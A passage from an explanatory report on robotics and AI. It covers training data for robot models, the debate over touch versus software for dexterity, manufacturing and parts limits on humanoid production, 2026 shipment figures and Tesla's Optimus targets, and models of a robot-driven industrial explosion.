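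Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude the year before. It could move the robot into position behind the ball, but it still failed to fetch the ball because it couldn't adjust quickly enough when the ball rolled off course. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics, so the gains came from general progress.

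Both parts of that result fit the tests by Berman and colleagues. Connecting to unfamiliar hardware and writing control programs are software tasks, at which language models now outperform most people. Nudging a rolling ball, by contrast, requires constant small corrections. General models are therefore replacing some of the engineers who set up robots sooner than they are replacing the models that move the robots. The ability to set up robots matters for AI risk because an AI system that gained access to a robot might be able to use it without an expert's help.

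### Why robot models are short of data

A lack of data helps explain why the largest manipulation models use only about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. In Epoch AI's data, which cover robot models up to June 2025, PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used the most training compute, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Nearly all of that went into its language model. By July 2025, frontier language models used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM-SayCan.

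The traditional source of robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. This gives exactly the data a robot needs, but each hour of data takes up an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With messier starting positions, DeepMind used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

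Pretraining reduces the amount of data each new skill needs. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of its Robot Olympics tasks. The variety of the data also matters. The company trained its π0.5 model on recordings from about 104 homes, and the model did nearly as well in new homes as one trained in those homes. If this holds for other chores, developers may need to collect data in hundreds of homes rather than millions.

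Pretrained skills can also move between robots. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer movements learned on one robot to another with a different body. Parada says the onboard version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. That makes data from one company's robots more valuable, because the next design doesn't have to be trained from scratch.

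Another approach is to train models on recordings of people instead of robots. Generalist AI, a US startup, trained the base versions of its GEN-0 and GEN-1 models without robot data. People wore low-cost devices that recorded them during millions of activities, and the startup later adapted the models to robots. The company says earlier general models with success rates above 90% depended on very large teleoperation datasets.

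Generalist AI reported in late 2025 that its models' performance on robot tasks improved predictably with more data and compute, a relationship known as a scaling law. Small models stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion parameters or more kept improving. Language-model developers were willing to spend heavily because similar scaling laws let them estimate the return before starting a training run. The robot result rests on one company's data, and predictable improvement on its tasks doesn't guarantee the same in unfamiliar homes.

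Video is even more plentiful. Some developers now start with a video-generating model, which has learned how scenes usually change, and train it to predict a robot's movements as well. The resulting world action model predicts both the robot's next movement and what the scene will look like afterward. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters. The model set a record on a robot-control leaderboard called RoboLab-120 with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model, and ran up to almost four times as fast. Runway's *Praxis-1* is another open model built this way.

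A 7-billion-parameter model can run on any of the robot computers described earlier, so this method could improve robots that work without a network link. But a video of a hand closing around a cup doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that the move into physical spaces is still at an early stage.

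Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, because a data center can run thousands of virtual robots at once. It works best for skills such as walking and balance, as in Figure's balance model, because these depend mostly on the weight and motion of rigid parts. The company SkildAI uses very large simulations with many different robot bodies, and its model can adapt when a motor jams or a limb is missing. Simulating a hand that folds a damp shirt is much harder, because small errors in friction or stretch change what happens next.

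These sources complement one another. Video can teach a model what a tidy room looks like, simulation can teach it to keep its balance, and recordings of people can teach it how hands approach an object. A smaller amount of robot data then adapts this knowledge to a particular robot. Whether this combination can teach the finest hand skills depends partly on how much those skills rely on touch.

### Hands or brains

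Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks today's humanoids are learning from the wrong data, as he argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people depend on them constantly. Someone with numb fingertips struggles to pick up and strike a match, even with perfect eyesight and working muscles.

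Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with images and speech because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare that kind of data, but no comparable tradition exists for touch. Training robots on videos of people therefore leaves out much of what makes people dexterous, however many videos are used.

The reply is that cameras and software can replace much of the sense of touch. A wrist camera can show a soft object deforming or a key tilting, and a motor's current rises when a finger meets resistance. Physical Intelligence provided the most striking evidence. Benjie Holson designed the Robot Olympics partly around tasks he thought would require a sense of force, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and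 simple grippers.

The robot's success in using a key is a weaker counterexample to Brooks's view than it seems. Rivière and Denain note that the robot took about five times as long as a person and that nobody showed it working on another lock. It also turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned the position of that lock. Brooks could accept that a robot can memorize a movement without a sense of touch and still doubt that it could open a door with an unfamiliar lock.

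Warehouse robots provide some support for Brooks. Vulcan, one of the most reliable manipulators in commercial use, has force sensors, and Amazon attributes the robot's ability to work in crowded storage compartments to its sense of touch. But sensors are of little use without a model that can use their readings. The language models in Berman and colleagues' kitchen test received force readings after every movement and still almost always failed.

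A fairer test keeps the same body and changes only what controls it. Figure's two models used the same robot for the same chores, and pretraining raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the camera's view. The model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% with the same arm and gripper. In Project Fetch, people with a handheld controller could nudge the ball home using a robot that Claude could not control well enough to do the same. In all three cases, the body could do more than its software achieved.

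These comparisons cover tidying, moving kitchen objects and pushing a ball, where a camera can usually see what matters. Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks where the camera's view is blocked. One of Epoch's tasks is to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case, where the hand hides the socket and the cable bends. As of February, no robot had attempted the whole task. The Chinese manufacturer CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, but those sockets are easy to reach and always in the same kind of place. A robot that could connect cables by feel in a machine it had never seen would be good evidence about how much touch is needed, especially if another robot without force sensors failed at the same task.

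For now, software seems to limit robots more than touch does in household chores, while the reverse may well be true in repair, assembly and other work in confined spaces. This affects how much warning people would get of new abilities. Better hands have to be manufactured and fitted, which takes time and is easy to see, but better software can reach every connected robot overnight. A robot bought to tidy a living room could therefore gain skills that neither its owner nor a regulator had considered when it was sold.

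## How many robots can be built, and how quickly

Robot numbers can't grow as fast as software spreads, because factories must build each robot from physical parts. In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots manufacturers worldwide made in 2025, across five form factors.

| Form factor | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
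| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids show the fastest growth but the least reliable trend, because an industry can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand much more easily than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell entry-level models for about $1,600 and have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

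If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid number much more speculative than the others.

### What sudden demand can do

Demand for robots would jump if they could do most manual work. To estimate how fast production could then grow, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks, mostly wars, when governments bought nearly everything that factories could make. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after each shock.

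| Case | Before | After | Speed-up (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

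In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, but from almost nothing, and the United States still needed four years to build the industry.

With a doubling time of ten months, output of four-legged robots grows 2.3-fold a year. A similar shock in this range would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, doubling output every five to eight months. Output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

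Denain and Rivière don't know whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could replace most manual labor might attract far more money than any wartime program. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and a robot company can't do that.

### Building the factories

Building a new factory sets a minimum delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is no object. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more.

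Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes about 6 to 10 months in the United States. Tesla said in its report for the second quarter of 2026 that it had cleared out two car lines in Fremont, California, and begun construction for its Optimus humanoid. Production had started by October 21, so the conversion probably took less than seven months, although the lines are still far from full output.

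Denain and Rivière estimated how much factory space it would take to make robots, based on Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot plant. The company says the plant will eventually make 10,000 humanoids a year, and they assumed it would reach 60% of that. With the same output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

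The plant currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. If it never got beyond 500, the same output would require 12 times as much floor space. But the assumed output per square foot is close to that of car factories, which make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet, so it seems achievable once production is routine. The space and workforce required would not be extraordinary for a large manufacturing country.

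### The part that would run out first

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers.

A reducer is a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A knee or shoulder has to move slowly and forcefully, so the reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. Suppose a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of one newton-meter. A 100-to-1 reducer would turn the joint 30 times a minute with almost 100 newton-meters, enough to hold ten kilograms at the end of a one-meter arm.

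The gears must also fit together closely. A tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder would let a hand 70 centimeters away move by more than a millimeter. Manufacturers therefore work to tolerances of micrometers, or thousandths of a millimeter.

A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière based their estimate on a fairly simple robot with six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to about 500,000 of these robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids.

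| Component | Most humanoids per year | Most four-legged robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
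| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Each limit assumes that robot makers get the whole world supply, which other industries also need, so the practical limits are lower. But some robot companies make their own parts, and estimates based on outside suppliers could miss some of that output. Unitree, for example, develops its own motors and reducers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026).

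More dexterous hands would further limit how many robots can be built. Denain and Rivière say the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry copied such designs. If a robot needed 66 reducers instead of 22, and all the extra ones were strain wave gears, the 12 million strain wave gears that factories make each year would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Existing suppliers also might not be able to make the gears small enough for fingers. But warehouses and light manufacturing don't need the most dexterous hands, and robots have already done some precise tasks with simple grippers.

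Reducer production can also expand. It doesn't require the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting lower profits, as they did with solar panels and batteries. Denain and Rivière regard a doubling by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums. If demand surged suddenly, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible.

### Output at the end of 2030

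The study combines these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of production at full speed. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030, not the number of robots in use.

| Form factor | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
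| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Historical growth rates alone would have given an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids. The estimates based on factory capacity and parts supply are lower because both take time to expand. Drone production can expand fastest, since people can assemble drones without a purpose-built factory.

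Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They don't model a superintelligent AI directing it, and they mostly set aside robots that assemble more robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones. Either omission could make the estimates too low.

Even 10 million humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. At that rate, factories would need a century to make one billion. If output instead kept doubling every year, the total built would pass one billion in the seventh year. How soon robots could replace most human labor therefore depends more on whether production keeps growing after 2030 than on the exact level it reaches by then.

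### Has the trend held in 2026?

The humanoid trend has roughly held since the study appeared in April. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts Counterpoint's latest count at over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the same period, up from 5,100 a year earlier.

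The doubling times below are calculated from these figures. The rows for Counterpoint compare average monthly rates, measured from the middle of each period.

| Comparison | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, all of 2025 to January–September 2026 | 3.2-fold in 10.5 months | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint, first half of 2026 to third quarter | 1.5-fold in 4.5 months | 8.3 months |
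| IDC, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 5.3-fold in 12 months | 5.0 months |
| TechNode, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.7-fold in 12 months | 6.3 months |

The longer comparisons fit Epoch's six-month doubling time. Growth may have slowed since the spring, but a single quarter is weak evidence. Denain and Rivière's scenario already allows for a slowdown, with humanoid output reaching about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Starting from the third-quarter rate, output would reach that level even if it doubled only every ten months.

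The sources may not count the same things. Epoch estimated production, while Counterpoint counted "installations" for 2025 and shipments for 2026. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of more than 13,000 humanoids, and IDC (2026) gives more than 18,000. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000. The doubling time would then be 5.8 months using Omdia's 2025 figure, or 7.6 months using IDC's.

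Estimates for early 2026 vary even more. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, more than the other trackers counted worldwide.

### Who makes them, and who buys them

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by a count reported in TechNode, and 95% by IDC's count. Counterpoint Research (2026) ranked AgiBot first with 9,700 robots, or 43% of the world total, and Unitree second with more than 7,000, or 31%. A rule that applied only to these two companies would cover about three quarters of new humanoids, but either China would have to adopt it or other countries would have to impose it on imports.

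Company targets are less reliable than these counts. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September. It made more than 5,000 of those before 2026, which leaves fewer than 15,000 for the year so far. Unless the target includes many robots of other kinds, AgiBot will miss it by a wide margin.

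Most buyers don't use humanoids as workers. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performances, research and collecting training data. Another 19% were for service and guidance, such as greeting visitors and working in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

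TechNode reports instead that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes robots that dance at events, since China has a busy rental market for them. Counterpoint's more detailed breakdown is the better guide to how many humanoids do physical work. Counterpoint's forecasts of use look less dependable. In January 2026 it predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, four times the share that factories and warehouses had in the first half of 2026.

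### Tesla's targets

Tesla shipped few humanoids in 2025 but has some of the most ambitious production plans. Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). That is about a million a year, and one week's output would exceed the world total for 2025. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla gave no such number in its quarterly update and called the operation an "early ramp".

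| Target | When stated | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Before 2026 | A few hundred |
| A million-a-year line by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Early production only |
| First production line started before the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Met in October |
| 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 | October 2026 | No published count |
| 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | September 2026 | Not yet due |

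The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* gives the 2025 target and says Tesla probably missed it. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla among companies that each shipped 150 to 500 robots that year. Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had nearly 5% of the market implies up to 800. Tesla therefore reached between 3% and 16% of its target.

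*Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) describes the nearer goal of 1,000 robots a week. Even if Tesla reaches that goal on time, it would have to increase output 20-fold in 2027, doubling every 2.8 months. None of the wartime industries in Epoch's comparison grew even fivefold in a year.

Parts would also be an obstacle. A million robots a year is twice what the world's current supply of planetary reducers could support. According to a transcript from AllMind, Musk told investors that there is no supply chain for Optimus, so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself. He also said the first stage of the production ramp would be "quite flat and long".

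The hand is also difficult to make because it has more than 100 parts and takes a long time to assemble. Its touch sensors wear out too quickly, so Tesla is working on a replaceable sensor glove to avoid replacing the whole hand when a sensor fails. *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes the hands as the component disrupting the timeline.

In December Musk again predicted production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. But he gave no number of robots, and Tesla's latest report has only a dash for Optimus production capacity, as *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) noted. Tesla started its first line on schedule, so it may well be making thousands of robots a month by late 2027, but twenty thousand a week looks very unlikely.

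### From shipments to usable labor

Shipment figures overstate how much work robots can do. Most humanoids go to buyers who want them for performances or research. Those in factories are slower than people, need help when they fail and spend time under repair. They also take time to set up. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, though it later cut this to one or two weeks for copies of the same station.

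Suppose 18% of the 38,000 humanoids shipped in nine months, or about 6,800, went to factories and warehouses, the same share as in the first half of the year. At a quarter of human speed, each would do five hours' worth of human work a day, like Figure's package sorter, or four if it was out of order a fifth of the time. At four hours each, they would do the work of about 3,400 people on eight-hour shifts, or one person for every 11 humanoids shipped. The labor needed to supervise and repair the robots would reduce the gain further.

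Better software could raise this figure without any new robots. If the same 6,800 machines worked at human speed, they would do the work of about 13,700 people. Usable labor could grow much faster than production for a few years. The robots sold for shows and laboratories would add less, because many are small models, such as Unitree's G1, that can't do heavy work whatever their software.

Durability matters more as the fleet grows, because new robots must first replace the ones that wear out. If factories made a million humanoids a year and each lasted three years, the fleet would stop growing at 3 million, or at 1 million if each lasted only one year. Musk has acknowledged that Optimus still needs design changes before it can run for long periods without frequent breakdowns.

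## Robots that build robots

The production estimates for 2030 assume that people build and run the factories. If robots could do that work, each generation of machines could help make the next, and output would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar conclude that the number of robots could double about once a year at first, and eventually every few days or weeks.

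They expect a whole network of mines, factories and machines to replicate together, rather than any single robot copying itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the first robots would probably be humanoid, because today's equipment is designed for human workers, but later ones could take whatever shape was most efficient.

### Why physical growth would come second

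Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before manual work. AI research tasks are less varied than physical ones, and companies already have documents and meeting notes that show how people do the research. Mistakes in software also do less damage than mistakes with machinery. The order could partly reverse if companies deployed millions of general-purpose robots before AI could do most office work.

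Physical growth should also be slower at first. The amount of calculation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. They base that range partly on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40%.

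Copying makes an even larger difference. A developer can train a model in months and then run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to manufacture a million robots.

### From directed workers to tiny machines

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and advise each one on what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, firms organize production about three times as well, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. Together these make a 12-fold gain, which they round to tenfold. In their summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years.

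The first gain depends on AI bringing an average worker up to roughly the level of the top 0.1%, who produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average in the cited studies. The threefold gain from better organization looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, gives much lower figures in the four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A US plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. Using that gain of roughly 17% in place of the threefold gain would reduce the total from twelvefold to a little under fivefold. Even that much output would require more machines and materials, which better instructions can't supply.

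In the second stage, robots gradually take over manual work until they can do every job needed to make more robots. Growth then becomes self-reinforcing, because the new robots can help build more.

The third stage relies on very small machines, because small things can replicate faster. Small things have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material more quickly, which helps explain why some bacteria double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar imagine atomic-scale machines that could build almost anything. This is the most speculative part of their argument, since nobody has built such machines.

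### How long the first doubling takes

The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly it could double if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. The first compares the value of an industry's buildings and equipment with the value it adds each year:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

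In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. If all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Automated factories could run at night, which should more than offset the cost of robot labor. AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labor in design and management shortens it to about one year.

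The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

Binder checks the estimate with US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. From these he calculates how quickly an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work but nothing else about production changed. The results in the table are for factories that run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance.

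| Included in the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Each row adds to the ones above it. Robots account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing version of this economy, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's first method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both estimates also assume full automation, which today's robots are far from achieving.

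Today's economy also makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow this fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. With realistic delays, energy production in the model takes four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second time.

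### Learning by production

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 2^(−n/r)

Here r is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost. Each doubling cuts the cost by 50% if r is 1, by 21% if r is 3 and by 13% if r is 5. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

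Nobody has reliable data on r for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from related sectors.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot population would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The evidence is rough, because ARK Invest doesn't provide its raw data, and the figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that research on robots would double whenever the robot population did.

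### Working the model

Suppose the first doubling takes T years, and the doubling time halves after every r doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/r) times as long as the one before. If T is one year and r is 3, the first four doublings take 1.0, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years. Adding up the whole series gives

total time = T / (1 − 2^(−1/r))

The sum is finite despite including infinitely many doublings, because the later ones take almost no time. Real growth would stop accelerating at some physical limit, but the formula still gives a good approximation of the time needed to reach it. With T at one year and r at 3, the number of robots would be doubling every week after about 4.8 years and 17 doublings, and there would be roughly 140,000 times as many as at the start.

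| r | Time to 1,000 times as many robots, T = 1 year | Time to the limit, T = 1 year | Time to the limit, T = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years | 24 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years | 39 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years | 75 years |

The last row lies outside Forethought's range but within the ranges for energy and chemicals. The total time is proportional to T, so if the first doubling takes five years, an explosion that would otherwise finish within a decade lasts between 10 and 39 years for Forethought's values of r. That would give a government far more time to respond.

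Binder's model of the transition suggests something in between. Its first doubling is slow because the economy starts with the wrong mix of factories, and that problem fades as the mix changes. For example, if the first two doublings took 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in one of his middle cases, and the one-year model with r at 3 applied from then on, the total would be 11.4 years.

### Missing parts and scarce metals

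If robots couldn't make some essential part, the whole system could grow only as fast as the industry that supplied that part. At present, for example, the supply of precision gears would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses the similar problem of tasks that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That would take about three years in the model with T at one year and r at 3.

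This reply works better for tasks that many people can learn than for advanced chips, which require highly specialized machines. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that the industry can compensate for long lead times by expanding more. But he hadn't investigated the question in detail.

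Declining ore quality matters more for copper than for any other metal. Mines now dig ore that contains about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, they would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of metal. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

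Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining accounts for only about 1% of economic output, so metal supply seems unlikely to prevent the first few doublings. But Binder's estimates for metals only go up to an economy ten times larger, while Davidson and Hadshar's route to doubling within days involves up to a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025.

### Delays that intelligence can't remove

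Construction delays hardly matter when an economy doubles every year, but they matter a great deal when it tries to double every week. Binder shows why with a simple model in which new equipment starts working only after a fixed delay:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Suppose the delay is three months. An economy that would otherwise double in a year would take 14 months. If equipment then became 100 times cheaper, the doubling time would fall to about a month, compared with less than four days without the delay. For the economy to double every week, robots would have to build and start up new factories within weeks. Tesla's Shanghai factory, one of the fastest large projects so far, took months, but Binder thinks weeks are possible for light, short-lived plants.

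Experiments cause similar delays. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better robot hardware depends on physical tests. It describes projects funded by the British research agency ARIA, including electronic skin, artificial muscles and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. An AI system could suggest where to put the sensors in a robot's skin, but a simulation is a poor substitute for testing the material through a month of hard use.

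One reader replied that the hardware may already be good enough. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and a very capable AI should do at least as well. Binder's annual doubling also requires no research once robots can replace workers. The objection therefore applies mainly to when the loop starts and how far it can accelerate. A larger fleet could run more tests at once, but a month-long wear test would still take a month. If robots were doubling every week, their number would grow almost 20-fold in that time.

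### When learning slows

Learning could also slow as designs mature and the cost of materials becomes a larger share of the total. In the model with T at one year and r at 3, if learning stopped once the doubling time had fallen to three months, robots would still multiply a thousandfold in 4.6 years, compared with 4.4 years if learning continued and ten years with no learning. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the case for doubling within days much more than the case for very fast growth.

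US history is a more serious warning that experience may not make an economy copy itself faster. Binder calculates that the rate at which the US economy could have reproduced itself with free labor has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies learned to replace workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each unit of output.

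Companies with almost free robot labor would have the opposite incentive. They could bring back older methods that use more labor and less equipment, and build cheap machines that last only a few years. Binder estimates that such changes, using only existing or historical methods, would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some parts of the estimate are well supported, such as eliminating offices, but others extrapolate far beyond the data.

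Every part of the loop would also have to keep improving. Davidson and Hadshar concede that if factories or infrastructure had a worse learning curve than robots, and no substitute existed, they could hold back everything else.

### Would governments allow it?

Governments could ban self-replicating industry or take a long time to approve it. Binder's fastest estimates assume that permits take no time. But ordinary regulation might not slow growth much. In Binder's first model, the economy can still double in about 1.4 years with an average delay of two years for every structure.

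A ban would do more, but Binder doubts it would last. If one US state refused the robots, a neighboring state could host them and collect the profits. If one country refused, a rival that doubled its production every year would be producing four times as much after two years. He expects some government would eventually allow them.

This argument is stronger for a single country than for a coalition. A government that wanted the robots would still need advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through a handful of countries. If those countries agreed to restrict chips, they could delay the loop elsewhere, at least until someone built a second supply chain. Competition also explains only why governments might want rapid growth once the technology exists. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion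 is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

### Energy payback

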